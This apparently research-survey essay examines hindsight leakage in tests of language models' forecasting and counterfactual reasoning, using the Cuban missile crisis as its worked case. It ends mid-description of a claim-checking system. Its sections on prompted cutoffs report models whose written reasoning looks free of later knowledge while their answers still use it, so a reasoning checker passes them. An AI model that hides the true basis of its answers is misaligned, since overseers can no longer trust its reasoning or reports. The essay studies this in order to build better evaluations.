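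The mechanic seems right, although nobody could have predicted the freak crash when the plane left. Edgington concludes that the relevant probability is the one that held while the antecedent could still have come true, adjusted for later facts that bear on the result and do not depend causally on the antecedent. The crash qualifies because it would have happened whether or not the traveller was aboard.

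Philosophers disagree about how to handle such cases. In *Out of the Closet*, Ahmed discusses a case in which you bet on heads and the coin lands tails. It is natural to think that you would have won if you had bet on tails, which holds the result of the toss fixed. On a simple theory that considers only the chances before the toss, you would have had a 50% chance of winning. Ahmed notes that such examples appear to refute the simple theory.

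In the Cuban case, suppose a storm had crossed the island on the day planned for the air strike. A model's account of the strike should include the storm, since no decision in Washington caused the weather. It should also include the tactical nuclear missiles the Soviets already had in Cuba. The Soviet ships that turned back did so because of the blockade, so a model can use their retreat to estimate how cautious Khrushchev was, but it should not have them turn back in a world without a blockade.

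The same rule applies to luck. A lucky event that would have happened under either policy should be included in both branches, while luck in how a particular captain reacted to an interception should be included only in the branch with the blockade. The independence assumed in calculating the 0.46 is therefore reasonable if most of the luck was specific to the blockade.

Edgington also disputes that there is a hidden fact for the answer to match. She imagines a bag in which 90% of the red balls have a black spot. It was 90% likely that you would have got a spot if you had picked a red ball, but she doubts that even God could know whether you would have got one. In Bodik's framework, by contrast, every patient has a definite outcome under the treatment they did not receive. If Edgington is right, 0.46 is not an estimate of an unobserved yes-or-no fact about the air strike, and marking the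 answer true or false is the wrong way to score it.

The kinds of question therefore permit different information:

| Question | What the model may use | What the test should exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | Information available on the as-of date | All later information |
| Conditional | The same, plus the antecedent and whatever it suggests about the situation | All later information |
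| Interventional | The same, plus the antecedent, but with no inference from it to its causes | All later information |
| Counterfactual | Also later discoveries about the situation, the actual outcome as evidence about it, and later events that the change would not have affected | Consequences of the actual choice, if the model carries them into the other branch |

Models often break the rule in the last row. CoBe consists of 2,377 short scenarios that a model must rewrite after a hypothetical change. In one, a surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules surgery, and the model must describe what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy instead. Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture from the scenario. It answered a conditional question about the kind of patient who is recommended physiotherapy, instead of the counterfactual question about this patient. A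 model that made the same mistake about Cuba might invent a more aggressive Kennedy or a graver threat to explain an air strike.

Raghavan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 53.94%, and that models were especially prone to changing things that the edit should not have affected. Developers have since released stronger models. A single error of any kind made an answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the answers, including its own, but it agreed closely with human experts. The scenarios are mostly everyday ones that the models could not have recalled from memory, so the errors are probably failures of reasoning. Memory causes additional problems when the questions are about famous episodes.

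### Leaning towards what happened

The simplest distortion is a bias towards the actual outcome when the question's premise points to a different one. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on problems that required combining a new premise with stored facts. The models often used only those facts. Extra training on such problems did not reliably fix this and often damaged the stored knowledge. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) attributes models' poor results under false premises mainly to conflict with their stored knowledge, and notes that larger models often rely on that knowledge instead of the premise.

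One possible reason is that the training text records what followed from the choices people made, but rarely what would have followed from other choices. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) argues that a model trained on such data can approximate only the factual half of the problem. This explanation is incomplete, because people also often write about hypothetical worlds.

Older experiments suggest that knowledge of the facts does not always stop a model from following a counterfactual premise. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) gave models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and tested whether they favoured cabbages or fish as the food families would give their cats. On a large set of constructed items, GPT-3 preferred the cabbages 71% of the time, against 2.5% when the text described cats as carnivores. Models overrode the facts more strongly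 when they had better knowledge of them. However, most models seemed to be responding to the word "vegetarians". When the next sentence began "In reality", GPT-2's preference for cabbages barely changed, though GPT-3's fell to 28%.

These experiments used models far weaker than today's, and none covered crises with well-known outcomes. An evaluator could test whether a known outcome biases answers about such crises by choosing an adversary for whom the actual outcome should shift the answer in the opposite direction.

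Suppose that one type of adversary gives way to quiet pressure but not to public humiliation, and withdraws with probability 0.9 under a blockade and 0.1 under an air strike. Another type responds mainly to force, and withdraws with probability 0.1 under a blockade and 0.5 under a strike. If the two types are equally likely, the chance of a withdrawal under a strike is again 0.30 beforehand. A withdrawal under the blockade raises the probability of the first type to 0.9, so the correct answer for the strike falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. A model biased towards the remembered withdrawal would instead raise its estimate above 0.30.

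### Treating the ending as inevitable

A model can also infer too much from the outcome. If the irresolute and resolute adversaries in the earlier example instead withdraw under a blockade with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a withdrawal is only weak evidence of irresolution and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of a withdrawal under an air strike should therefore be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A model that treats the withdrawal as proof of irresolution will give 0.50. It is allowed to use the outcome to estimate the adversary's resolve, but its estimate does not account for how easily either type of adversary could have acted differently.

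Human experts are prone to a similar distortion. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017; first published in 2001) studied professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject suggestions that an outcome their theory explained had nearly gone the other way. A model trained on such experts' writing may reproduce their confidence.

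*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) provides some evidence that history is unusually hard for models. In its tests of causal reasoning, 33 of the 42 scenarios that at least four of six models failed came from history, which made up only a fifth of all the scenarios. The paper attributes this to historical events happening only once and to historians' preference for single-cause stories, which the training text repeats as settled truth. That is plausible, but the count of failures doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the historical scenarios were simply harder.

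Stories with a single cause could produce the pattern in the second row of the earlier table, where the blockade gets too much credit. A belief that the Soviets were bound to give way whatever Kennedy did would produce something closer to the last row. Both treat the ending as inevitable, but the second makes the blockade's effect look too small.

### Counterfactuals that historians have already written

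Finally, a model may have read someone's answer to the counterfactual question itself. Tetlock and Belkin's *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* includes a chapter by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein on counterfactuals and the Cuban missile crisis. In *Facing Nuclear War* (2023), Lebow and co-authors conclude from counterfactual analysis of the crisis that the risk of unintended and runaway escalation was higher than people generally assume. A model asked about an air strike could repeat such arguments fluently, with the right names and mechanisms, without doing any causal reasoning of its own.

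Recalling a published answer to a counterfactual question differs from recalling an outcome because the published answer may be wrong. If a model and a panel of historians agree that a strike would have led to war, they may agree only because the model's training text includes the books the historians read. Agreement among several models is no better evidence, since their training text overlaps heavily.

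An evaluator cannot exclude historians' writings about a counterfactual as easily as a leaked outcome. Answers to a counterfactual question may use later discoveries about the situation, and historians publish those discoveries in the same books as their verdicts on what would have happened. Grading rules help a little. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) penalises generic alternate-history summaries, but a detailed summary of a good chapter from one of these books would presumably pass.

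A better defence is to ask about options that Kennedy's advisers considered but later writers neglected, and to compare the answers with those about the air strike. If a model reasons well about the strike but badly about a neglected option, its reasoning about the strike probably comes partly from later writing, unless the neglected option is also harder to think about.

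## Models and questions with a real cutoff before the outcome

A model can't recall an outcome that was absent from its training text. Evaluators can therefore test a current model on events from after its training. For older events, they need a dated model, which is trained from scratch only on text from before a fixed date. Every current model has been trained on text about the Cuban missile crisis, so a clean test on the crisis would need a dated model whose training text stopped in October 1962.

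### Why a stated cutoff is not enough

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, but they do not promise that the model knows nothing about later events. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when President Biden met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November, after the model's original stated cutoff.

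This may not be a leak. The press was already discussing a visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues accept that the model could have guessed the date. But the model's first answer is also weak evidence, because a model can learn to deny knowledge of anything after its official cutoff.

Later information can also reach a model after its main training. The stated cutoff may cover only the bulk text, and further training on users' preferences between answers can bring in a little news from later months. System prompts can contain more, and the one for Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* adds that small updates to a released model could introduce new data, though the company has never seen this in its own tests.

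The release date is a firm bound on a model's knowledge, provided that the developer does not later change the model or its system prompt. Paleka and colleagues also consider a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but developers have been shortening the gap between cutoff and release, so the buffer may end at about the release date anyway. If a test uses only questions that resolve after release, none are available on the day a model comes out, and the evaluator must wait for outcomes, as in the slow live test that a backtest was supposed to replace. Even under the looser rule of trusting stated cutoffs, FutureSearch puts the usable window at a few months. Testing on events from a year ago or more would require the previous generation of models.

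### Keeping the answer out of the search results

A model with a sound cutoff can still look up the outcome if it has a search tool. Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* covered 393 questions and 38,879 pages. The filter let through at least one page with a major leak for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 41%. Only 457 pages, about 1.2%, revealed the answer, but they affected many questions because the searches returned roughly 100 pages for each.

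The audit identified four ways in which this happens:

- Site owners update old pages. A missile-test database from 2017 appeared in a search limited to before November 2021, but it listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles sit beside new ones. A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- A page can give the answer away by omission. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.
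- The date on a page can be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update and reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

To measure the effect, the audit tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 93 questions from 2025 that each had at least one page giving the answer. The model's average Brier score was 0.108 with the pages that leaked most, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages. On these questions, nearly all the apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leaks. Leaks would inflate performance less across a whole test, because these were the worst-affected questions.

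Pages for older questions contained later information more often, since site owners have had longer to update them. More than 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained some, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025.

Deleting the leaky pages afterwards does not fully fix the test. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page may have contained misleading evidence before its owner updated it. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that evidence, so a test without the page is too easy. The search engine's ranking can also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

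A better remedy is to copy the pages when the question is first asked. Liptay and colleagues did this for Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025. They stored about 16.2 million pages, about 8.7 million of them distinct. They also dropped questions whose answers people could already have known when the questions were posed, and left out Claude Opus 4.7 because it had shown leakage.

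Some bias may remain even here. According to the audit of date filters, the original version of the company's storage system ranked stored pages with a live Google search, so present-day ideas of relevance could affect which pages an agent saw first.

Because the store never changes, researchers can rerun a forecast under different conditions. When Liptay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prepared summary of the evidence instead of letting it search, its Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153. A good score in the original test therefore partly reflects skill at finding evidence. Evaluators who want to measure causal reasoning would do better to give every model the same documents.

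In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a searchable store of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, saved in monthly copies that stay fixed even if users later edit the originals. Each question has its own as-of date, and the search tool returns only posts created before it. The questions come from 216 resolved markets on the betting site Polymarket, with the as-of date set to the day before each market closed. The market's price on that date serves as a human forecast for comparison. Access to the posts improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.234 to 0.179.

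Hindcast's archive only prevents outcomes from leaking through search. To prevent models from remembering the outcomes, Ye and colleagues had to use models older than the events, and the largest had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), which is small by current standards. Their choice of questions may also make search look more useful than it was at the time. An automated judge rated how strongly the posts supported the outcome that occurred, and the benchmark favoured markets with strong coverage. If those posts mostly supported the correct outcome, the benchmark favoured markets where search was likely to help, which nobody could have identified at the time.

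### A war recorded as it unfolded

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) preserves the models' answers as well as the evidence. It tests models whose training cutoffs came before war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February 2026. The study covers 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first Israeli and American strikes, Qatar's halt to energy production and an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. At each moment, the models received only news published by then. They answered 42 questions that events could later settle and five open-ended ones. The paper is dated 18 March, when the war was still going on.

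The models often went beyond leaders' statements to consider deterrence, supplies and the military resources already committed. Some expected escalation before the fighting began. They reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political signals among many governments, which is consistent with the misjudgments of leaders that experts found in Bench to the Future 2. As news came in, the models shifted from expecting quick containment to expecting a longer, more entrenched conflict.

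Li and colleagues do not present their study as a forecasting benchmark, and it would make a poor one because its 42 questions are all about eight days of one war and are far from independent. The team also chose the moments with some hindsight. They asked five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, and people were less likely to remember an alarm that came to nothing.

The archive of answers is probably more useful than the scores. Later models will have been trained on accounts of the war, but the answers from March 2026 will remain unchanged, just as the minutes of Kennedy's meetings record what his advisers expected before the outcome was known. A future study could ask, at each moment, about every option a government was known to be considering. Nobody could score the answers about rejected options, but the outcome could not have influenced them.

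### Training a model only on old text

Developers of a dated model have to keep later text out of both the bulk training data and the examples that teach the model to follow instructions. The examples are easy to overlook, but most ready-made ones come from present-day writers or modern AI models, and either source can introduce later knowledge.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They had GPT-4.1 judge whether each example conversation referred to anything that appeared, or became important, after 1999. They kept only the roughly 425,000 conversations that it passed with the highest confidence.

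Each version was tested for leaks by having it complete a list of American presidents and sentences about major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Across the series, the models got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right from before their cutoffs, and none right from after. This makes a large leak unlikely. The test is less good at detecting smaller leaks, since a model that fails to name the winner of an election may still have absorbed a hint about the result.

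Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The team sorted pages by the date a web archive copied them, not the date printed on the page. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't contain news from 2016, so the copying date sets a firm limit on how recent the text can be, just as a model's release date does for its training data.

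Yan and colleagues created the instruction examples by having a modern model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn documents from each year into questions and answers. A program then rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the source document nor on a fixed list of connecting words, such as pronouns and conjunctions. This made it hard for the model to add facts from after the document's year.

They checked the result by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. On company news headlines from successive quarters, the 2020 model's perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff, as it should if the model had seen no later news. The other models showed the same pattern at their cutoffs.

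### How later text gets into old books

Books and journals from before the web are harder to date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from digitised books in Harvard's library. The team removed modern additions such as ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses, and built the model's vocabulary of word pieces from the old text alone.

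The finished model nevertheless contained information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to an ambiguity in the library's records. The main date for a book is the year of printing, but for a journal it can be the year the series began. A 1960s volume of a journal that started before 1913 could therefore pass the filter.

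*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how later information can get into the training text of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a cutoff at the end of 1930. An old work may come with a modern introduction or footnotes, or its record may give the wrong date. Modern AI transcription tools also sometimes insert modern facts when reading a scanned page. The team filtered the text for anachronisms, but an early, smaller version of talkie still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

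Luo and colleagues tried to measure such leaks by asking several historical models about 1,744 events from before and after their cutoffs. One version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some further correct information for only 0.1% of the later events and 6.2% of the earlier ones, which its training text was supposed to cover. A model that recalls so little of its own period would also miss most of what had leaked. If it recalls leaked events about as often as earlier ones, roughly 1.6% of the later events were in its training text. The true share could well be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall.

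The version of talkie trained for conversation did much better on the earlier events, at 34.5%. It also showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the later ones, by a looser standard that did not require the year. Leaks are likely to matter more as models with a cutoff date improve, because a model that retains more of its training data can learn more from a single document from after the cutoff.

### What hindsight was worth in stock forecasts

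Researchers can also use dated models to estimate how much hindsight improves a model's answers, by comparing versions with different cutoffs. Most of this work has used share prices. Researchers give a model a headline about a company, ask whether the news is good or bad for the shares, and compare the answer with the next day's return.

Early results suggested that hindsight added little. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared trading strategies by their Sharpe ratio, roughly the average return divided by how much it varies. The strategy based on their dated models had a ratio of 4.80, compared with 4.90 for one based on Llama 3.1, an ordinary model. They concluded that the bias was modest but could vary with the model and the task.

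The gap was wider in the later test, where ChronoGPT-Instruct had a ratio of 0.95 and two ordinary models had ratios of 1.53 and 1.76. Those two models had also trained on far more text, so the gap reflects both hindsight and ability. A third ordinary model had a ratio of only 0.38, despite any hindsight it had. He and colleagues again judged the bias modest, partly because their version with the latest cutoff did not perform best in every earlier period.

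Yan and colleagues found clearer signs of hindsight in ratings of 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024. They rated each year's headlines with the version of DatedGPT from the year before and again with the 2024 version, which was trained on later text. The difference between the two ratings helped to predict next-day returns, even after controlling for the earlier version's rating. An increase of one standard deviation in that difference went with an extra 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) of return, which they call the lookahead premium.

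This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because the premium doesn't measure how much hindsight inflated the forecasts. Used alone, the earlier versions' ratings were worth 28.3 basis points and the 2024 version's were worth 33.0, about a sixth more. The Sharpe ratios were 3.20 and 3.65.

Hindsight may also not account for the whole premium. Two models that know equally little about the future will misread different headlines, so adding a second rating can cancel some of the first one's errors and produce a premium without any leak. Repeating the test with two model versions that both predate the headlines would measure this effect.

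*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) also reports that portfolios built with dated models performed close to those built with models that had seen later text. The bias in this kind of task looks real but fairly small. It is unlikely to be as small for a famous crisis, because any history of the Cuban missile crisis explains how it ended, while few people write about how one company's shares moved on the day after one headline.

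### Too few episodes, or too weak a model

Recent questions let evaluators test strong models, but they cover few strategic episodes. About 11% of the questions in Bench to the Future 2, or roughly 150, concern international security and diplomacy, and questions about the same crisis tend to resolve together. Recent questions also go out of date quickly. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their set cannot test models with more recent cutoffs, so someone has to keep collecting new questions and pages.

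Dated models make decades of episodes available for testing, but they are much weaker than frontier models. The 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four choices per question, which is about what guessing would achieve. In side-by-side comparisons, ChronoGPT-Instruct's answers beat those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model from 2024, at most 17% of the time. Such models can sort headlines and may be useful as statistical controls, but if one failed to predict the effects of a blockade, we could infer nothing from that about a frontier model.

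Dated models score poorly partly because of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Evaluators should therefore question a dated model in the language of its period. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin trained on modern web text and found that removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in their scores.

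Larger models should help too. Kelly and colleagues found that training models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of date-filtered text substantially narrowed the gap with ordinary models. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a great improvement, but that version of ChatGPT dates from 2022, and evaluators want to know about models that governments and companies might consult now.

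The options for October 1962 are especially poor. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but each has only 110 million parameters, less than a hundredth of talkie's size. TypewriterLM is better suited to the July 1914 crisis. After checking that its training text contains no wartime journals, an evaluator could ask it whether Russia would mobilise if Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. It would probably answer badly, because it can recall few events even from its own period.

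A real cutoff removes one distortion from conditional questions, because knowledge of what happened can't exaggerate or hide the difference between a model's forecasts for two options. But the forecast for the rejected option still can't be scored, because that option has no outcome. Bench to the Future 2 contains no conditional questions, though Liptay and colleagues propose adding them to a later version because they are harder and may be more useful for decisions.

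A real cutoff helps with counterfactual questions because the evaluator can decide when to give the model the outcome. The evaluator can ask for a forecast, then reveal what happened, then ask what would have followed from a different choice. In the earlier invented example, the model's answer about the air strike should rise from 30% to 46%. At least where the assumptions are explicit, the evaluator can check whether the answer moved in the right direction and by a sensible amount. A model already trained on the outcome could give the first answer only by setting that information aside.

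## Telling or training a model to ignore what it knows

An evaluator who wants a current model's forecasts as of 20 October 1962 has to get it to set aside how the Cuban missile crisis ended. The easiest method is a prompted cutoff, an instruction to answer as if it knew of nothing that happened after a given date. More elaborate methods check the model's written reasoning for later information or train the model to leave such information out. Under all of these methods the model still has the later knowledge, which a dated model does not, so the evaluator has to find out whether that knowledge still affects the answers.

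### Forgetting a fact and forgetting its consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models that their memory ended on 31 December of a given year, and that they must assume they had never learned anything later. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. The team then asked three kinds of question:

- Direct facts (675 questions), such as who the US president is. With a cutoff of 2022 the answer should be Joe Biden, not Donald Trump. The models succeeded about 82.5% of the time.
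- Word meanings (303 questions). With a cutoff of around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The success rate was about 70.0%.
- Outcomes that a later event changed (689 questions), where the question does not mention that event. The success rate was about 19.2%.

One question of the last kind is in which year the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff of 2018. The Games took place in 2021 because of Covid-19, but a model with no information about the pandemic would answer 2020, the year originally planned. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to recognize that "2021" depends on information from after the cutoff. Gao and colleagues call these questions counterfactual, but they are ordinary forecasts from an earlier date.

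The 19.2% is the most worrying figure for tests of strategy, because much of what a model knows about a crisis bears on a question only indirectly. Khrushchev's retreat under the blockade affects the answer to a question about an American air strike on Cuba, even though the question is not about how the crisis actually ended. A prompted cutoff might therefore work better on the realised branch than on the other. In the earlier example, the honest forecasts of a Soviet withdrawal were 60% with a blockade and 50% without. If the instruction cuts the extraction weight to 0.1 for the first forecast but leaves it at 0.5 for the second, the model gives 0.64 and 0.75. The blockade then seems to reduce the chance of a withdrawal by 11 points.

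Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of them with one wording of the instruction and 70% with another, and OpenAI's o3 on 48% and 53%. GPT-4o scored 14% and 20%, and DeepSeek-V3 15% and 13%.

### Why a second test gave different figures

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used the same indirect questions and one of the same instructions, but GPT-4o's success rate was 50.5%. The two teams counted success differently:

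| | Gao and colleagues | Asai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All 689 | Only those that every tested model answers correctly without a cutoff |
| Answer options | Two | Four |
| Success | The answer changes when the cutoff is added | Strict: the model picks the answer that fits the cutoff. Loose: it picks anything but the true answer |
| GPT-4o, same instruction | 14.4% | 50.5% strict, 56.7% loose |

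The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. Gao and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three checking models could answer it without a cutoff, so some of the tested models may not have known the true answer. A model that thought the Olympics took place in 2020 would give the same answer with and without the cutoff, which would count as a failure. Asai and colleagues removed such cases. The extra options also make the loose measure easier to satisfy, since a model's answer can differ from the true one in three ways instead of one.

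The teams seem to disagree about reasoning as well. When Asai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the instruction, GPT-4o's strict success rate fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. In one example, the model was asked when YouTube launched its Partner Program, with a cutoff of 2005. Its reasoning noted that YouTube was founded in 2005 and that the programme followed in 2007, which it was supposed to ignore, and it answered 2007.

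But Gao and colleagues compared separate models, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3 differ from the others in their whole training. Asai and colleagues instead compared each model with and without a short written explanation. Their third model, gpt-oss-120b, already reasons before it answers, and asking for an explanation hardly changed its result (61.6% without, 61.2% with). Plausibly, a brief explanation retrieves forbidden facts, while a model trained to reason at length more often identifies them as forbidden.

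Asai and colleagues got better results by asking the model for less. One of their prompts has the model first state its own cutoff in a sentence, and another has it give one sentence of relevant facts with their years. Using both in that order raised GPT-4o's strict success rate to 66.4%. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" led to less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both worked better before the question than after it. These prompts all set the same cutoff, so a model that understood it well should not be so sensitive to the phrasing.

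### Acting ignorant and being ignorant

In the YouTube example, "Never launched" counts as the correct answer. But a person in 2004 would not have heard of YouTube and would have no reason to prefer that answer to the three dates offered. To choose it reliably, a model has to know that YouTube came later.

Asai and colleagues also asked whether each of 900 historical events, from the 13th century onwards, had ever occurred. They set the cutoff at or before each event, so the correct answer was always no. They included only events that the model could date correctly, so that missing knowledge could not explain a failure. This means that it could not explain a success either.

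In another example, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2020 had to answer whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had passed a bill to that effect on 9 June 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered no, which is correct under the cutoff.

These success rates therefore measure compliance, but a backtest needs the probability that a forecaster would have given without the knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can give this probability, using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. The models had to answer as if it were 1 January 2023. If they could set their knowledge aside, they should have scored about equally well on both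 groups.

The models did better on questions whose answers they could have read. Telling them to ignore what they knew closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, a nuclear crisis would be close to the worst case.

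The 52% probably overstates the leakage, because a forecaster without hindsight in January 2023 would have had to look much further ahead for the later questions. The earlier questions resolved before April 2024 and the later ones after January 2025. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GPT-5.1 gives more convincing evidence. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, whose outcomes only DeepSeek could have learned in training, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions whose outcomes neither model could have learned (0.23 against 0.21). *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) likewise found that instructions did not stop models from recalling economic data.

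Li and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning and found that over 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the gap remained. Reasoning models made slightly fewer such references than non-reasoning models but had larger gaps when they answered directly (0.086 against 0.064). This comparison is weakened by the team's decision to class two gpt-oss models as non-reasoning, although OpenAI released them as reasoning models. Either way, someone checking the explanations for later knowledge would have passed nearly all of them.

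### Over-correction

A model told or trained to ignore the true answer can also overcorrect, moving its forecast too far from that answer. Suppose an honest forecaster on 20 October 1962 would have given a 60% chance of a Soviet withdrawal, and such a model might give 30%. Its Brier score would be 0.49 instead of 0.16, so the backtest would understate its forecasting ability. In the convex-pull formula, this forecast corresponds to an extraction weight of −0.75, which is outside the allowed range.

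Some measures of leakage reward this behaviour. For questions with a single outcome, Ding and colleagues count any answer that matches the true outcome as a leak if the event came after the cutoff. A forecaster who expected Khrushchev to back down, without knowing that he did, would be counted as leaking.

The indirect questions of Gao and colleagues have a related weakness. They all concern events that upset people's expectations, so the answer that fits the cutoff always differs from what happened. A model could do very well by giving the most plausible answer other than the true one. To catch this, an evaluator should include events that went as planned. For example, a model given a 2010 cutoff should still say that the London Olympics will take place in 2012.

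Over-correction also complicates the test that Li and colleagues used. If a model leaks on some questions and over-corrects on others, the two errors can cancel in the average Brier score. The gap could then be zero even though hindsight distorted nearly all of the individual forecasts. The danger is greater for a pair of conditional forecasts, because a model is most likely to over-correct on the branch whose outcome it knows. If it lowers the 60% forecast for the blockade to 40% and leaves the other forecast at 50%, a helpful policy will look harmful.

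### The same figures under a false date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) looked for leakage without knowing what the model would have forecast without it. They gave models three American statistics (the central bank's interest rate, economic growth and inflation) and asked them to forecast one of the three a year ahead. One prompt gave the real date of the statistics, such as 15 May 2005. The other gave identical figures but dated them 15 February 2030. In both prompts, they told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures supplied.

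A model that followed the instruction would use no specific information about either date, so its two sets of forecasts should look alike. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the exercise for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with a cutoff three years before each real date, and drew 100 forecasts for each prompt. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, the three models tested, failed the test on all three statistics, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The two sets of forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020.

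In November 2008, growth was low and inflation fairly high, which could point to a recession or to overheating. When given the real date, the models mostly predicted a recession, but when given the false date, they put more emphasis on inflation. Kimi-K2 often referred openly to events after its cutoff in its explanations. DeepSeek-V3.1 often did not, and gave quite sensible arguments based on the low interest rate. The only sign of hindsight was that it reached a different conclusion from the same figures under another date.

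This is good evidence of an effect that the written reasoning conceals, but it does not show that the models used the outcome itself. A 2005 cutoff also rules out knowing that a crisis was under way in November 2008, which anyone forecasting that month would have known. When Eliseev and Seleznev moved the cutoff up to the forecast date, as in an ordinary backtest, the forecasts still differed, but legitimate background knowledge could explain that. They did find at least one clear case of hindsight, in which Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

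The test also assumes that a model treats all dates beyond its knowledge alike. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the cutoff at August 2025 and varying the forecast date up to 2035. The forecasts changed a little, and Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but for most dates these changes were much smaller than the differences between forecasts for real and false dates.

It would be hard to run such a test on the Cuban missile crisis because a model would recognise Soviet missiles in Cuba whatever date the prompt gave, whereas three economic statistics do not identify a year by themselves.

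### Checking the reasoning claim by claim

Since instructions are unreliable, Zhang and colleagues built a system called TimeSPEC that enforces the cutoff from outside. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches the web with a date filter and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A supervising program splits the reasons into single claims. It accepts timeless facts, rejects claims that are leaks by their nature, and looks up when the rest first became public.
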